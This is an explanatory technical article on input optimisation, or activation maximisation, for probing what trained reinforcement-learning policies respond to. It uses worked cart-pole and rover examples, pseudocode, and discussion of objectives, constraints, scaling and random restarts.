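# Input optimisation for probing what a trained reinforcement-learning policy responds to

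## What does input optimisation ask of a trained policy?

Input optimisation is a way of studying a trained neural network. The researcher keeps the network's internal numbers fixed, picks one of its outputs, and adjusts the input until that output is as high as the search can make it. Researchers in image recognition mostly call this activation maximisation. Applied to a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that has learned to act by trial and reward, the procedure produces an observation at which the agent strongly favours a chosen action or predicts an unusually good or bad outcome. Most of the difficulty lies in working out what one can conclude from that observation.

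### Observations, actions and predictions

Cart-pole is a standard test problem that is simple enough to follow by hand. A cart slides along a track with a pole hinged to its top, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. At each time step the agent receives an observation made up of four numbers, which the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documentation lists as the cart's position, the cart's velocity, the pole's angle, and the pole's angular velocity (how fast it is tipping). The agent earns a reward of 1 for every step. The episode ends if the pole leans more than 12 degrees from vertical or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. A rollout is a record of the observations the agent received and the actions it took while running in its environment.

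The policy is the function that turns an observation into an action. Here it is a neural network whose weights are the numbers set by training. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a primer on key reinforcement-learning concepts, compares a policy that chooses among a few actions to a classifier. The last layer gives each action a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

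A made-up policy with a single layer shows the arithmetic. Let positive numbers mean "to the right", write x for position, v for velocity, θ for the angle in radians and ω for angular velocity, and let the logit for pushing right be

R = 0.1x + 0.2v + 4θ + ω

with −R as the logit for pushing left. Suppose the cart is slightly right of centre and drifting left, while the pole leans right by just under 6 degrees and is still tipping: x = 0.5, v = −0.5, θ = 0.1, ω = 0.2. Then R = 0.05 − 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.55. The logit for pushing left is −0.55, so the action margin, the gap between the chosen action and its best rival, is 1.1. Softmax turns that gap into a 75 per cent probability of pushing right. To say that a policy "prefers" an action is shorthand for a positive margin and implies nothing about wishes.

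Many agents also estimate how much reward they will receive. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) defines the value function as the return, or total reward, expected from a given state onwards, and a Q-value as the return expected from taking a particular action in that state. In cart-pole, ignoring the discount that training methods usually apply to later rewards, a value of 120 means a prediction that the pole will stay up for another 120 steps. Some agents act on these estimates directly: a deep Q-network, or DQN, outputs one Q-value per action, and the agent takes the action with the highest. Other agents use separate networks to predict return and choose actions. In *Using Part-based Representations for Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirtas, Tsampazis and colleagues (2024) trained a cart-pole agent with two networks: an actor that picks the push,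 and a critic that guides the actor's training and is not used afterwards. An input that maximises the critic's output therefore reveals something about a prediction, but not necessarily about what the agent would do.

Most published work concerns agents that take images as input, which makes the observation far larger. An Atari agent usually receives the four most recent frames, in grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers instead of four.

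### Changing the input and leaving the weights alone

Input optimisation uses much the same mathematics as training, but adjusts the policy's input instead of its weights. During training, the agent acts, the environment returns rewards, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make rewarding actions more probable. Kirtas and colleagues trained an actor network with four inputs, two hidden layers of ten units and two outputs, adjusting its 182 weights and biases over 10,000 episodes. They then froze those weights and adjusted the four numbers of the observation, towards a forward push in one set of runs and a backward push in another, to see which measurements mattered for each action.

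In general terms, let f(o, w) be the chosen output of a network with weights w when it receives observation o, and let B be the set of observations that the researcher permits. Input optimisation looks for

o* = the o in B for which f(o, w) is highest, with w fixed.

The output f can be an action's logit, the action margin, a Q-value, the value estimate or the activity of a single hidden unit. For an action, the question is which input would make the network most prefer that action.

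That expression includes neither the reward nor the environment. The search uses only the network, so it doesn't check whether a cart could ever reach o*. For the same reason, it needs the set B to limit which observations it considers. In the made-up policy every weight in R is positive, so R grows as any of the four numbers grows. The Farama Foundation gives position a ceiling of 4.8 and the angle a ceiling of about 0.418 radians, or 24 degrees, but it sets no limit on either velocity, so R has no maximum within those bounds. If the researcher caps both velocities at 3, the answer is the corner of the permitted box, x = 4.8, v = 3, θ = 0.418, ω = 3, where R is about 5.75 and the probability of pushing right exceeds 99.99 per cent. This answer is correct, but the policy will never have to act on that observation, because the cart's position and the pole's angle are both at twice the limits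 that end an episode.

### Saliency, recorded examples and counterfactuals

People easily confuse input optimisation with three other methods that take the same network and the same kind of input, partly because the terminology is inconsistent. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) uses its title to mean generating examples of what a network responds to, and contrasts this with attribution, which studies which part of a given example produced a response. It notes that some of the literature has also called attribution "feature visualization".

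Attribution usually produces a saliency map, a picture of which parts of one observation most affected the output. In the cart-pole example, a simple version multiplies each number by its weight in the action margin. The angle then contributes 0.8 of the total of 1.1, the angular velocity 0.4 and the position 0.1, while the cart's leftward drift subtracts 0.2. If the pole were upright, the angle would contribute nothing, although its weight would be the same. Saliency therefore depends on the observation someone supplies. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, treat this as the fundamental difference from their own method, which generates the observation. A saliency map can explain one decision well, but it doesn't show the researcher which decisions to examine.

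Searching for dataset examples is more closely related to input optimisation. The researcher runs recorded observations through the network and keeps those that most activate an output or a unit. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) introduces a tool that ranks a game-playing agent's observations by how strongly they activate a chosen filter, then cuts out the patch of the screen responsible. The paper uses it to confirm that one unit in an agent trained on Seaquest, a game of submarines and divers, responds most to submarines. Every example found this way comes from the agent's own play, which is a considerable advantage.

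The main drawbacks of using recorded examples are gaps in coverage and correlated features. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, point out that the most informative image may be missing from the collection, and that a unit which fires at a picture of a bird on a branch may be responding to the bird or the branch. In cart-pole, the same ambiguity would arise if the cart happened to be moving right whenever the pole leaned right in the recorded rollouts. The top-ranked recordings for "push right" would then show both, even if the policy's weight on velocity was zero. A search that follows the network's gradient would change the angle and leave the velocity at its starting value. Olah and colleagues also argue that optimisation separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies it, but they grant that recorded examples show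 the whole range from weak to strong responses, whereas optimisation generally returns one extreme case.

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input that would change the output, and researchers generally look for the smallest such change. In the example, if only the angle may change, it has to fall from 0.1 to just below −0.0375 radians, about two degrees to the left of vertical. At that point the policy is almost evenly split between its two actions. Counterfactual search therefore ends at the boundary between actions, close to where it began, while input optimisation continues away from the boundary for as long as the score rises. The two methods can still use nearly identical search procedures. Nguyen and colleagues note that activation maximisation starting from a real photograph easily produces an adversarial example, such as a picture of a school bus altered so slightly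 that it still looks like a bus, but which the network labels an ostrich. Whether such a result counts as a counterfactual or an optimised input depends largely on whether the search penalised distance from the photograph.

### From single units to game-playing agents

Input optimisation has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at a particular orientation. Physiologists call such an image the cell's preferred stimulus. With an artificial network, the experimenter can use the gradient to work out how to change an image to strengthen a unit's response, instead of trying one image after another.

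Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) gave the method its name in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. People could already inspect the first layer of an image network by displaying its weights as pictures, but they had no comparable view of the layers above. Erhan and colleagues considered collecting the images that most excite a unit, but objected that this leaves open how many to keep and how to combine them, and unnecessarily restricts the search to the dataset. They instead kept the trained parameters fixed and used optimisation to find the input, among all inputs of a given overall size, that maximises the unit's activation. They tried this on networks that had learned, without labels, from handwritten digits and from small patches of natural images.

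Neither kind of network made decisions. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman brought the method closer to policies in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), where they applied it to the output units of image classifiers. Each output unit stands for a class such as "bell pepper", and the optimised image shows what raises the network's score for that class. The same method can show what raises an agent's score for an action. The core of the method has hardly changed since. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, still define it as gradient ascent on the input with frozen parameters, and they apply it to vision transformers as well as older image networks. The techniques for keeping the optimised images recognisable changed more between 2009 and 2025.

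Researchers began applying input optimisation to game-playing agents around 2018. In December 2018, Such and colleagues released a collection of trained agents covering seven learning algorithms and 55 Atari games. They connected it to Lucid, a library for visualising image networks, so that anyone could synthesise inputs for a chosen unit. Rupprecht and colleagues followed in April 2019 with a study of agents in Atari games and a driving simulator. They reported finding no earlier use of activation maximisation on reinforcement-learning agents, but the 2018 release was one. The two groups were most likely working at the same time. Later in 2019, *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* used the method as one of its tests of agents controlling simulated robot arms.

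### Why use it on an agent

Recorded data are a weaker guide to an agent than to an image classifier, because the agent's own behaviour determines what gets recorded, and a better agent produces a narrower range of observations. For example, a competent cart-pole policy keeps the pole near vertical, so its rollouts will contain thousands of observations with the pole leaning a degree or two and perhaps none with it at ten degrees and falling fast. The rollouts therefore give little indication of how the policy would respond if a knock to the cart put the pole in that state.

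Researchers can write test scenarios by hand for a simple task such as cart-pole, but this becomes much harder when the space of situations is large. Rupprecht and colleagues give the example of a self-driving agent, where nobody can list every combination of drivers, pedestrians, cyclists and weather, even in simulation. A hand-built test set covers only the failures its builders thought of. In input optimisation, the researcher instead specifies a response, such as "brake hard" or "expect a very low return", and the search finds a situation that produces it. If that situation gives no sensible reason to brake, the researcher has a possible flaw to investigate that a prepared test would not have revealed.

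The method also places few restrictions on how the agent was trained. Rupprecht and colleagues require only that training is over and the parameters stay fixed. Their method does not depend on the learning algorithm, and they trained some of their agents themselves and took others, already trained, from a public repository. The search does normally require access to the weights, because it uses the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Gradient-free methods exist, but they can only try inputs and compare scores.

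A drawback of searching beyond recorded rollouts is that the score guiding the search does not distinguish situations the agent happens to avoid from situations the environment cannot produce. For example, the made-up cart-pole policy above gives a higher score to a pole at 24 degrees than to one at ten degrees and falling, although only the second is a fair test of the policy.

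## How is an observation optimised while the policy's weights stay fixed?

A short loop repeatedly uses calculus to find the direction in which the chosen output rises fastest and moves the observation that way. If a move takes the observation outside the permitted set, the loop brings it back before continuing. The loop is easy to write, but choosing the output, units and limits takes more care, because these choices can change which input appears to drive the policy.

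### The loop

The researcher first chooses the objective f, such as the action margin for pushing right, and then a starting point. Searches over images usually start from random noise. In cart-pole, the search could also start from a recorded observation or from the all-zero vector, which represents the cart standing still at the centre with the pole upright.

The next step is to compute the gradient of f with respect to the observation. For cart-pole, this gradient is four numbers, each giving the rate at which f changes as one measurement increases and the other three stay fixed. Backpropagation, which training uses to compute how each weight affects the output, can also compute these four numbers by applying the chain rule one step further, to the inputs of the first layer.

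The observation then moves a small distance along the gradient. Write g for the gradient, η for the step size and P for the operation that returns the nearest permitted observation. The update rule is

o ← P(o + ηg).

If the permitted set is a box, with a lower and upper limit for each number, P resets any number beyond a limit to that limit. If the set is a ball of radius r around zero, P shrinks any observation longer than r until its length is r. Many implementations also divide g by its own length, so that every step covers the same distance however steep f is. The whole procedure is then:

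```
choose objective f, permitted set B, step size η, number of steps K
o ← starting point in B
best ← o
repeat K times:
    g ← gradient of f with respect to o      # weights stay fixed
    if length(g) = 0: stop
    o ← o + η · g / length(g)
    o ← nearest point of B to o
    if f(o) > f(best): best ← o
return best, f(best)
```

*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* uses nearly the same procedure for its robot-arm agents. It starts by drawing each pixel value at random between 0 and 1, then takes 20 steps of length 0.1, clamping the values to that range after each step. It also blurs, shifts and rescales the image during the optimisation, a remedy specific to pictures.

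Nguyen and colleagues mention stopping either when the output passes a chosen threshold or after a set number of steps. Practice varies widely, and Zhu and Cangelosi run 1,000 steps for every image. The number of steps also limits how far the search can go, because K steps of length η cannot move the observation further than Kη from its start. In the robot-arm procedure that limit is 2. If the change is spread evenly over the 12,288 values in those agents' camera images, the gradient steps can change each value by only about 0.02.

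Getting the gradient out of reinforcement-learning software can be awkward. In *Creating saliency maps / activation maximization with trained policy*, a forum thread about the RLlib training library, abrandenb describes trying this with an agent that receives six numbers. The library's function for choosing an action converts the data internally, which breaks the chain of derivatives, and its gradient function returned arrays shaped like the network's weights. Calling the network directly produced the six derivatives, but abrandenb warned that this may skip steps the library performs outside the network. Passing the same observation through the library's action function and the direct call, then comparing the actions, would help check for this. If the actions differ, the search is optimising an input to something other than the deployed policy.

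### Which number to maximise

The simplest objective is the chosen action's logit, but maximising it can make that action less likely. Suppose a policy has two actions whose logits are 3u and 4u, where u is a single input. Raising u raises the first action's logit without limit, but the second logit rises faster, so the first action's probability falls to 0.27 at u = 1 and 0.12 at u = 2. Nguyen and colleagues describe the same effect in an image classifier, where maximising the score for "hartebeest", an African antelope, tends to produce a picture that also strongly activates "impala".

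Maximising the logarithm of the action's probability avoids this, because the probability already takes the rival actions into account. With ℓ for a logit, p for a probability and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the observation,

∇ log p(a) = ∇ℓ(a) − Σ p(b) ∇ℓ(b),

where the sum runs over all actions b, including a itself. The gradient therefore pushes the chosen logit up relative to the average of all the logits, weighted by probability. In the example above it equals −(1 − p), which is negative, so the search correctly lowers u.

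With two actions, the formula reduces to (1 − p)∇m, where m is the action margin, so the gradient shrinks as p approaches 1. Maximising the probability itself gives p(1 − p)∇m, which shrinks as p approaches either 0 or 1. The table shows the factor by which each objective scales the margin's gradient.

| Action margin | Probability of the action | Kept by probability | Kept by log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
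| −5 | 0.007 | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.005% | 0.005% |

A search that maximises the probability can therefore stall at the start if the policy strongly prefers the other action. Nguyen and colleagues attribute poor results in earlier work on classifiers to badly conditioned optimisation, and this stalling probably accounts for some of them. A search that maximises the log-probability stalls only once the policy is almost certain to choose the target action. That may be useful, since it stops the search from continuing to extreme inputs, but dividing the gradient by its length removes the effect.

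The action margin doesn't fade, and its sign shows whether the action wins. Its one technical drawback is that the gradient jumps whenever a different action becomes the strongest rival. Zhu and Cangelosi defend the plain logit by arguing that a high probability may only mean that the other logits are low. That concern is reasonable when a logit stands for evidence that a picture contains a ladybird, but it matters less for a policy, because adding 100 to every logit leaves each action's probability unchanged. Only the differences between logits affect what the agent does, so the margin is usually the better default.

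#### Continuous actions

Some agents output a quantity, such as a torque, instead of choosing from a list. Their policies commonly produce the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve from which the agent draws its action. The natural objective is the mean, but actions can still vary widely when the mean is high. If the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, the agent pushes in the opposite direction about 31 per cent of the time. A researcher who wants to know what the agent would reliably do therefore has to check the standard deviation too. This problem doesn't arise for the robot-arm agents in the domain-randomisation study, because they choose each movement from five discrete options and the margin applies to each movement separately.

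Limits on the action also shrink the gradient. *Closed-loop policy optimisation for cylinder wake control via differentiable simulation* (2026) trains a policy to control jets in the flow behind a cylinder, and limits the action to between −1.5 and 1.5 by applying 1.5 tanh(h) to the network's raw output h. The function's slope is 1.5 at h = 0 but about 0.015 at h = 3, so a search that maximised the bounded action would slow sharply once h passed 3. Maximising h instead ranks observations the same way and avoids the slowdown.

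#### Values and Q-values

For agents that estimate return, the objective can be one of those estimates. The simplest choice is the Q-value of one action, but like a logit, it can be high even when the agent would choose another action. For example, if an observation gives braking a Q-value of 50 and accelerating a Q-value of 51, a DQN would accelerate. The gap between the two Q-values is the right objective for studying which action the agent would take.

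Rupprecht and colleagues define objectives for other questions. To find situations in which the agent predicts a poor outcome whatever it does, they push down the highest Q-value. To find situations in which every action looks good, they push up the lowest. For situations where the choice matters most, they widen the gap between the highest and lowest. Instead of the exact maximum they use a smooth stand-in,

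Σ q e^(βq) / Σ e^(βq),

which is a weighted average of the Q-values q in which larger values count for more. For Q-values of 10, 9 and 2, the result is 9.73 with β = 1 and 9.99 with β = 5. The smooth version lets the search lower the two leading values together, where an exact maximum would switch abruptly from one to the other.

Another risk of optimising a prediction is that the search may find inputs where the prediction is wrong. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) addresses this in a related problem, an attack that slightly alters an agent's sensor readings to change its behaviour. The attack takes projected gradient steps within a small ball around the true state. It feeds the altered reading to the policy but calculates the Q-value of the resulting action at the true state, because the Q-function may not generalise well to unseen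 states. Input optimisation usually has no true state to use for this calculation, so a very high predicted return at an optimised input could mean that the agent recognises a good situation, or only that the estimate is unreliable there.

### One linear policy, several answers

The effect of units and limits is easiest to see in a policy where the exact optimum is known. Take a new made-up cart-pole policy whose action margin for pushing right is

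m = 0.1x + 0.5v + 4θ + ω,

or w · o with w = (0.1, 0.5, 4, 1). The gradient is w at every observation, so the starting point makes no difference to the final optimum.

Cohan, Kim and colleagues study policies built from ReLUs, units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Such a network divides the space of observations into regions and is exactly linear inside each one, so the analysis below applies within any single region. When the search crosses into another region, w changes, so searches from different starting points can end in different places.

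Suppose first that the permitted observations form a ball of radius 1. The optimum then points in the same direction as w, so it is w divided by its length of 4.15, which is (0.02, 0.12, 0.96, 0.24). Each input's share of the margin is its squared weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, so the pole's angle supplies 16/17.26, or 93 per cent. But this observation cannot occur during an episode, because its angle of 0.96 radians is 55 degrees and the episode ends at 12 degrees. The 93 per cent share is therefore not enough to conclude that the policy responds almost entirely to the angle.

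A box that respects the episode's limits seems more sensible. Suppose the position can range to 2.4, both velocities to 3 and the angle to 0.21 radians, in either direction. Each input now goes to its own limit whatever the size of its weight, so the optimum is the corner (2.4, 3, 0.21, 3). Each input contributes its weight multiplied by its limit to the margin, which gives 0.24, 1.5, 0.84 and 3. Angular velocity therefore supplies 54 per cent of the margin and the angle only 15 per cent. These percentages also depend on the velocity limits, which the researcher has to choose.

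Another option is to divide each input by its standard deviation across the agent's rollouts. Suppose the four inputs average zero and have standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5, 0.05 and 0.5. The weights on the rescaled inputs are then (0.05, 0.25, 0.2, 0.5). On a ball of radius 1 in these units, angular velocity supplies 70 per cent of the margin, and the angle's share falls to 11 per cent.

Changing the units alone can have just as large an effect. If the angle and angular velocity are in degrees instead of radians, a ball of radius 1 makes cart velocity the dominant input, at 94 per cent. The table gives all four optima in the original units.

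| Permitted observations | Optimum (x, v, θ, ω) | Margin | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius 1, radians | (0.02, 0.12, 0.96, 0.24) | 4.15 | Angle, 93% |
| Box with limits (2.4, 3, 0.21, 3) | (2.4, 3, 0.21, 3) | 5.58 | Angular velocity, 54% |
| Ball of radius 1, standard deviations | (0.04, 0.21, 0.02, 0.42) | 0.60 | Angular velocity, 70% |
| Ball of radius 1, degrees | (0.19, 0.97, 0.002, 0.001) | 0.51 | Cart velocity, 94% |

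The policy behaves identically in all four cases, so the "most important input" depends on the units and the constraint as well as the policy. A claim about it means little unless it specifies all three.

Rescaling changes the path of the search as well as where it ends. A gradient step in standardised units moves each original measurement by an amount proportional to its weight times s², where s is the measurement's standard deviation. In raw units, each step moves the angle four times as far as the angular velocity, but after standardisation it moves the angular velocity 25 times as far as the angle.

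Stopping the search early can favour yet another input. When the search starts from zero in the box above and takes steps of length 0.1 in raw units, the angle reaches its limit on the third step, while the position needs almost 1,000 steps to reach its own. After 20 steps, the observation is roughly (0.05, 0.24, 0.21, 0.48), and the angle supplies 58 per cent of the margin. By the end of the search, the angle supplies 15 per cent.

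Every choice of scaling affects the result, though some are easier to defend. If each input is scaled by its standard deviation over rollouts, a distance of 1 corresponds to an ordinary amount of variation. But the result then depends on how well the agent performs. A good policy keeps the pole close to vertical by reacting strongly to the angle, so the angle has a small standard deviation and looks unimportant. It is safer to repeat the search under two or three reasonable constraints and report how much of the result changes.

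### The evidence from real vector observations

The cart-pole experiment by Kirtas and colleagues appears to be the only direct published example of this method on vector observations. They scaled each measurement to lie between 0 and 1, so that an angle of 0.5 meant an upright pole, and ran five passes of gradient descent on the squared difference between the network's output and the target action. Starting with all four inputs at 0.5, optimising for a forward push raised the angle to 1, and optimising for a backward push lowered it close to 0. The other three inputs stayed near 0.5. Two random starts gave broadly the same result, and Kirtas and colleagues concluded that the angle is the most significant input.

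That conclusion fits the task, but the linear example is a reason to interpret it narrowly. A search of only five passes mostly reveals which input has the steepest gradient near the start. The scaling also depends on each velocity's range before it was mapped to between 0 and 1. In one random start, the pole was already leaning the right way, and the search barely changed the input. A shrinking gradient may be the cause, since the gradient of squared error on a probability shrinks even faster than that of the log-probability as the action becomes certain.

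Kirtas and colleagues also used an unusual policy, trained with no negative weights to make it easier to interpret. Increasing any input to such a network can never lower either logit, so an observation of all ones would maximise both the logit for pushing forward and the logit for pushing backward. Maximising the logit alone would not have distinguished the two actions, so the result depended on using the action's probability. Policies trained this way averaged 140 steps out of a possible 195 over five training runs, so the optimised inputs describe a policy that often failed.

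*S-REINFORCE* (2023) reached a somewhat different answer for cart-pole by fitting a short formula to the action probabilities as the network trained. In that formula, the push depends mainly on the pole's angle and angular velocity. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different policies and different versions of the environment. But the comparison suggests caution about any method that singles out one measurement as decisive.

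### Permitted numbers, impossible states

A box checks each number separately, while physics restricts them together, so even a box drawn inside the episode's limits can contain impossible combinations.

The Farama Foundation's pendulum environment, for example, gives the pendulum's angle as its cosine and sine, each between −1 and 1. For any real angle, the squares of these two numbers sum to 1. If a policy's score were the cosine plus the sine, a search that only kept each number within its range would end at (1, 1), a pair that no angle produces, with a score of 2. The highest score at a real angle is 1.41, at 45 degrees. Optimising the angle itself and computing its cosine and sine from it rules out impossible pairs.

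Cart-pole's restrictions are harder to state exactly because they come from how the system moves. OCaml's *package fehu*, which reproduces the standard environment, lists a push of 10 units of force, a cart of mass 1, a pole of mass 0.1 and a time step of 0.02 seconds. With the usual equations of motion, one push to the right on an upright pole raises the cart's velocity by about 0.20 and lowers the pole's angular velocity by about 0.29. From a standing start, repeated pushes to the right topple the pole to the left after about nine steps, with the cart still moving at less than 2. At the corner of the box in the linear example, the cart moves right at 3 while the pole tips right at 3. Pushes tend to drive those two velocities in opposite directions, so a normal rollout is very unlikely to contain this state, though it may not be strictly impossible.

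One could replace the box with an ellipsoid fitted to the rollouts, which accounts for correlations between measurements. Suppose the two velocities in the linear example have a correlation of −0.8 and the standard deviations stay as before. The optimum then has the cart moving left at 0.19 while the pole tips right at 0.38. This state is more believable, but the policy's weight on cart velocity is positive, so the leftward motion on its own counts against pushing right. It appears in the optimum only because the recordings usually pair it with a rightward tip. A tighter constraint therefore makes the observation more realistic but makes it harder to tell what came from the policy and what came from the data.

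### Inputs that need special handling

Many policies standardise their observations before the first layer, using a running mean and variance collected during training. The cylinder-wake policy does this and fixes those statistics at evaluation. They must also stay fixed during the search, because updating them with each trial observation would change the policy. The researcher can take steps in raw or standardised units, but should convert the result back to raw units before judging whether it is plausible.

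Gradient steps can turn a categorical input into a value that matches no category. Suppose a delivery robot receives its floor type as three numbers: (1, 0, 0) for carpet, (0, 1, 0) for tile and (0, 0, 1) for gravel. Gradient steps could end at (0.7, 0.9, 0), which describes no floor. With only a few categories, the simplest solution is to fix each one in turn, optimise the other inputs and keep the best result. This becomes impractical with many categorical inputs, because each combination of categories needs its own search. Three inputs with ten categories each would need 1,000 searches.

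When an observation is a stack of frames, optimisation can also produce impossible combinations across frames. For Atari agents, Such and colleagues optimise all four frames together, starting from noise. The objective does not require an object to be near its position in the previous frame. Copying one frame four times would guarantee consistency but rule out motion. A compromise is to keep three recorded frames and change only the newest.

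Inconsistent frames can reflect what the network responds to, rather than an artefact of the search. When Nguyen and colleagues optimised whole videos for a network that labels activities, the frames looked unrelated. The network also gave similar labels to real videos after their frames had been shuffled, so frame order had little effect on its labels.

A recurrent policy's output depends on its memory of earlier time steps as well as on the current observation, so an observation that makes it brake after one history may not do so after another. The researcher therefore has to decide what the memory contains during the search. Setting it to zero is convenient, but zeros match only the start of an episode and may put the network in an unfamiliar state later on. The domain-randomisation study, which froze its robot-arm agents' memory to see whether they used it, recommended the average of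 the values recorded in normal operation. That average can be a state that never occurs, so a stronger approach is to save the memory at several points in real rollouts and run the search once from each.

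## How much does the random starting point change the result?

The starting point hardly matters when a policy's gradient is the same everywhere, as in the linear cart-pole example. Only an input with a weight of exactly zero keeps its starting value. In a network with hidden layers, the starting point can determine which observation the search returns, or whether the search moves at all. Zhu and Cangelosi therefore describe gradient ascent as an attempt to find a local maximum. No small permitted change can raise the score of such an observation, but a better one may exist elsewhere.

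### A rover with two inputs

Suppose a rover chooses between slowing down and keeping its speed. Its policy receives two numbers between −1 and 1. The slope of the ground, a, runs from the steepest descent to the steepest climb, and the light level, b, runs from dark to bright. The action margin for slowing down is

m = 2·max(0, a − 0.2) + 3·max(0, −a − 0.4).

Each max is a hidden ReLU unit. One turns on for climbs above 0.2 and the other for descents below −0.4. On the gentler slopes in between, both units output zero and the policy's two actions tie. The light level does not appear in the formula.

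Now draw starting points uniformly from the permitted square. Slopes above 0.2 cover 0.8 of a range of 2, so 40 per cent of starts land there, and the search raises a to 1, where the margin is 1.6. Another 30 per cent land below −0.4, and the search lowers a to −1, where the margin is 1.8, the highest possible. For the remaining 30 per cent the gradient is exactly zero and the search stops at once. Here is one possible set of ten restarts in those proportions:

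| Where the search ends | Restarts | Margin | Final values of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 4 | 1.6 | −0.35, 0.92, −0.08, 0.23 |
| a = −1 | 3 | 1.8 | 0.80, −0.47, 0.12 |
| Never moves (a = 0.05, −0.18, 0.11) | 3 | 0 | 0.41, −0.66, −0.89 |

A longer search would not move from a = 1 to a = −1, because the margin would first have to fall from 1.6 to zero. More starts reach the steepest climb only because its region is wider. How often restarts reach an answer is therefore a poor guide to how highly the policy scores it.

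### Why some searches never move

When a ReLU unit's total input is negative, a small change to the observation doesn't change its output, so no gradient passes back through the unit. The search stalls if such units block every path from the observation to the objective.

A random start is unlikely to leave every unit off in a wide network with most of its units in use, but some policies rely on very few units. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, studied Atari agents that learn on top of an image encoder with fixed random weights. The Pong agents reached expert play with only 3 to 8 of the 64 units alive in the first trained layer. The rest were dead, meaning they output zero for every example the network saw. If an agent had three live units, and each was independently off at half of all random starts, all three would be off at one start in eight.

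A search that starts from random noise could also end up following units that play no part in the agent's actual play. This concern is based on Norton's explanation for the dead units, although Norton did not study input optimisation. Pong screens are so alike that, as points in the space of a unit's inputs, they form a tight cluster far from zero. The boundary between a unit's on and off sides usually doesn't pass through that cluster, so a unit can be off for every screen in the game and still turn on for random noise.

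A hidden tanh unit never switches off entirely, but it can flatten in the same way that slows a search on a bounded action. At an input of 5, its slope is about 0.0002. Beyond about 9, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the output to exactly 1, and the computed slope is then usually zero. Dai, Hayman and colleagues (2026), in *Computations of the Slice Genus and the Unknotting Number of Links*, had to prevent this in a policy that unties mathematical knots. The policy observes about 1,900 numbers on very different scales. Without rescaling, the large ones saturated the first tanh layer and the policy stopped depending on the state, so the researchers rescaled every number to a size of around 1 before it reached the network.

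If the researcher draws starting values from a much wider range than the policy was trained on, the gradient can be zero or extremely small. Dividing the gradient by its length doesn't help when it is zero, and when it is extremely small, its direction may be mostly rounding error.

The simplest remedy for a stalled search is to draw a new starting point. Another is to add random noise at every step until some unit turns on. In the rover example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would take about a dozen steps on average to carry a search from the middle of the flat stretch to its edge. Either way, the stalled run is worth recording, because it shows that the rover's policy does not respond to differences among gentle slopes.

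### How many restarts are enough?

Let p be the probability that a single random start leads to the best region. One start misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent starts all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one finds it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For the rover, p is 0.3, so one restart finds the best region 30 per cent of the time, three find it 66 per cent of the time and eight find it 94.2 per cent. Nine is the smallest number that reaches 95 per cent, with a 96 per cent chance. A 95 per cent chance of finding both the steepest climb and the steepest descent requires ten restarts.

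Published checks can use too few random starts. The cart-pole study by Kirtas and colleagues used two, and if 30 per cent of starts lead to a particular region, two starts have a 49 per cent chance of missing it.

In a real network, p is not known in advance. If n restarts produce no new answers, the researcher can be 95 per cent confident that any particular undiscovered region is reached from less than about 3/n of starting points. After 30 restarts, the search could easily have missed a region reached from 5 per cent of them. The number of restarts needed also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Suppose a policy had four separate inputs like the rover's slope, and its margin were the sum of four copies of the formula. A search would reach the best answer only if all four inputs started below −0.4, which happens with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.8 per cent. A 95 per cent chance of success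 would then take 369 restarts.

Restarting from different random points can reveal several kinds of input that the policy responds to, as well as help find the highest score. The rover slows down for both climbs and descents, and the two margins differ by only 0.2, so a researcher who kept only the best run would miss one of these responses.

### An ignored input can look like a preference

The light level, b, has no effect on the rover's margin, so the margin's gradient with respect to b is always zero and b stays at its random starting value. In the table, one of the best runs ends at a = −1 and b = 0.80. Someone who saw only that run might conclude that the rover slows down for steep descents in bright light. This mistake is easy to make because half of all single runs will leave b more than halfway from zero to one of its limits.

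Three runs of the search, each from a different random starting point, end at a = −1 with exactly the same margin but with light levels of 0.80, −0.47 and 0.12, so bright light is not required to reach that margin. A reader who saw only the run at 0.80 could wrongly conclude that it was.

A penalty that pulls the inputs towards zero hides this evidence. Suppose the researcher subtracts 0.1(a² + b²) from the margin to discourage extreme observations. Runs that start on steep slopes still reach a = 1 or −1, but the margin has no gradient in b, so the penalty shrinks b to zero in every run. Runs that would otherwise stall now drift to (0, 0). All the runs therefore end at (1, 0), (−1, 0) or (0, 0), and the policy appears to prefer medium light. Starting every search at b = 0 would have the same effect. One way to check is to penalise b's distance from 0.5 instead. If b then moves to 0.5, the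 medium light was a result of the penalty, not the policy.

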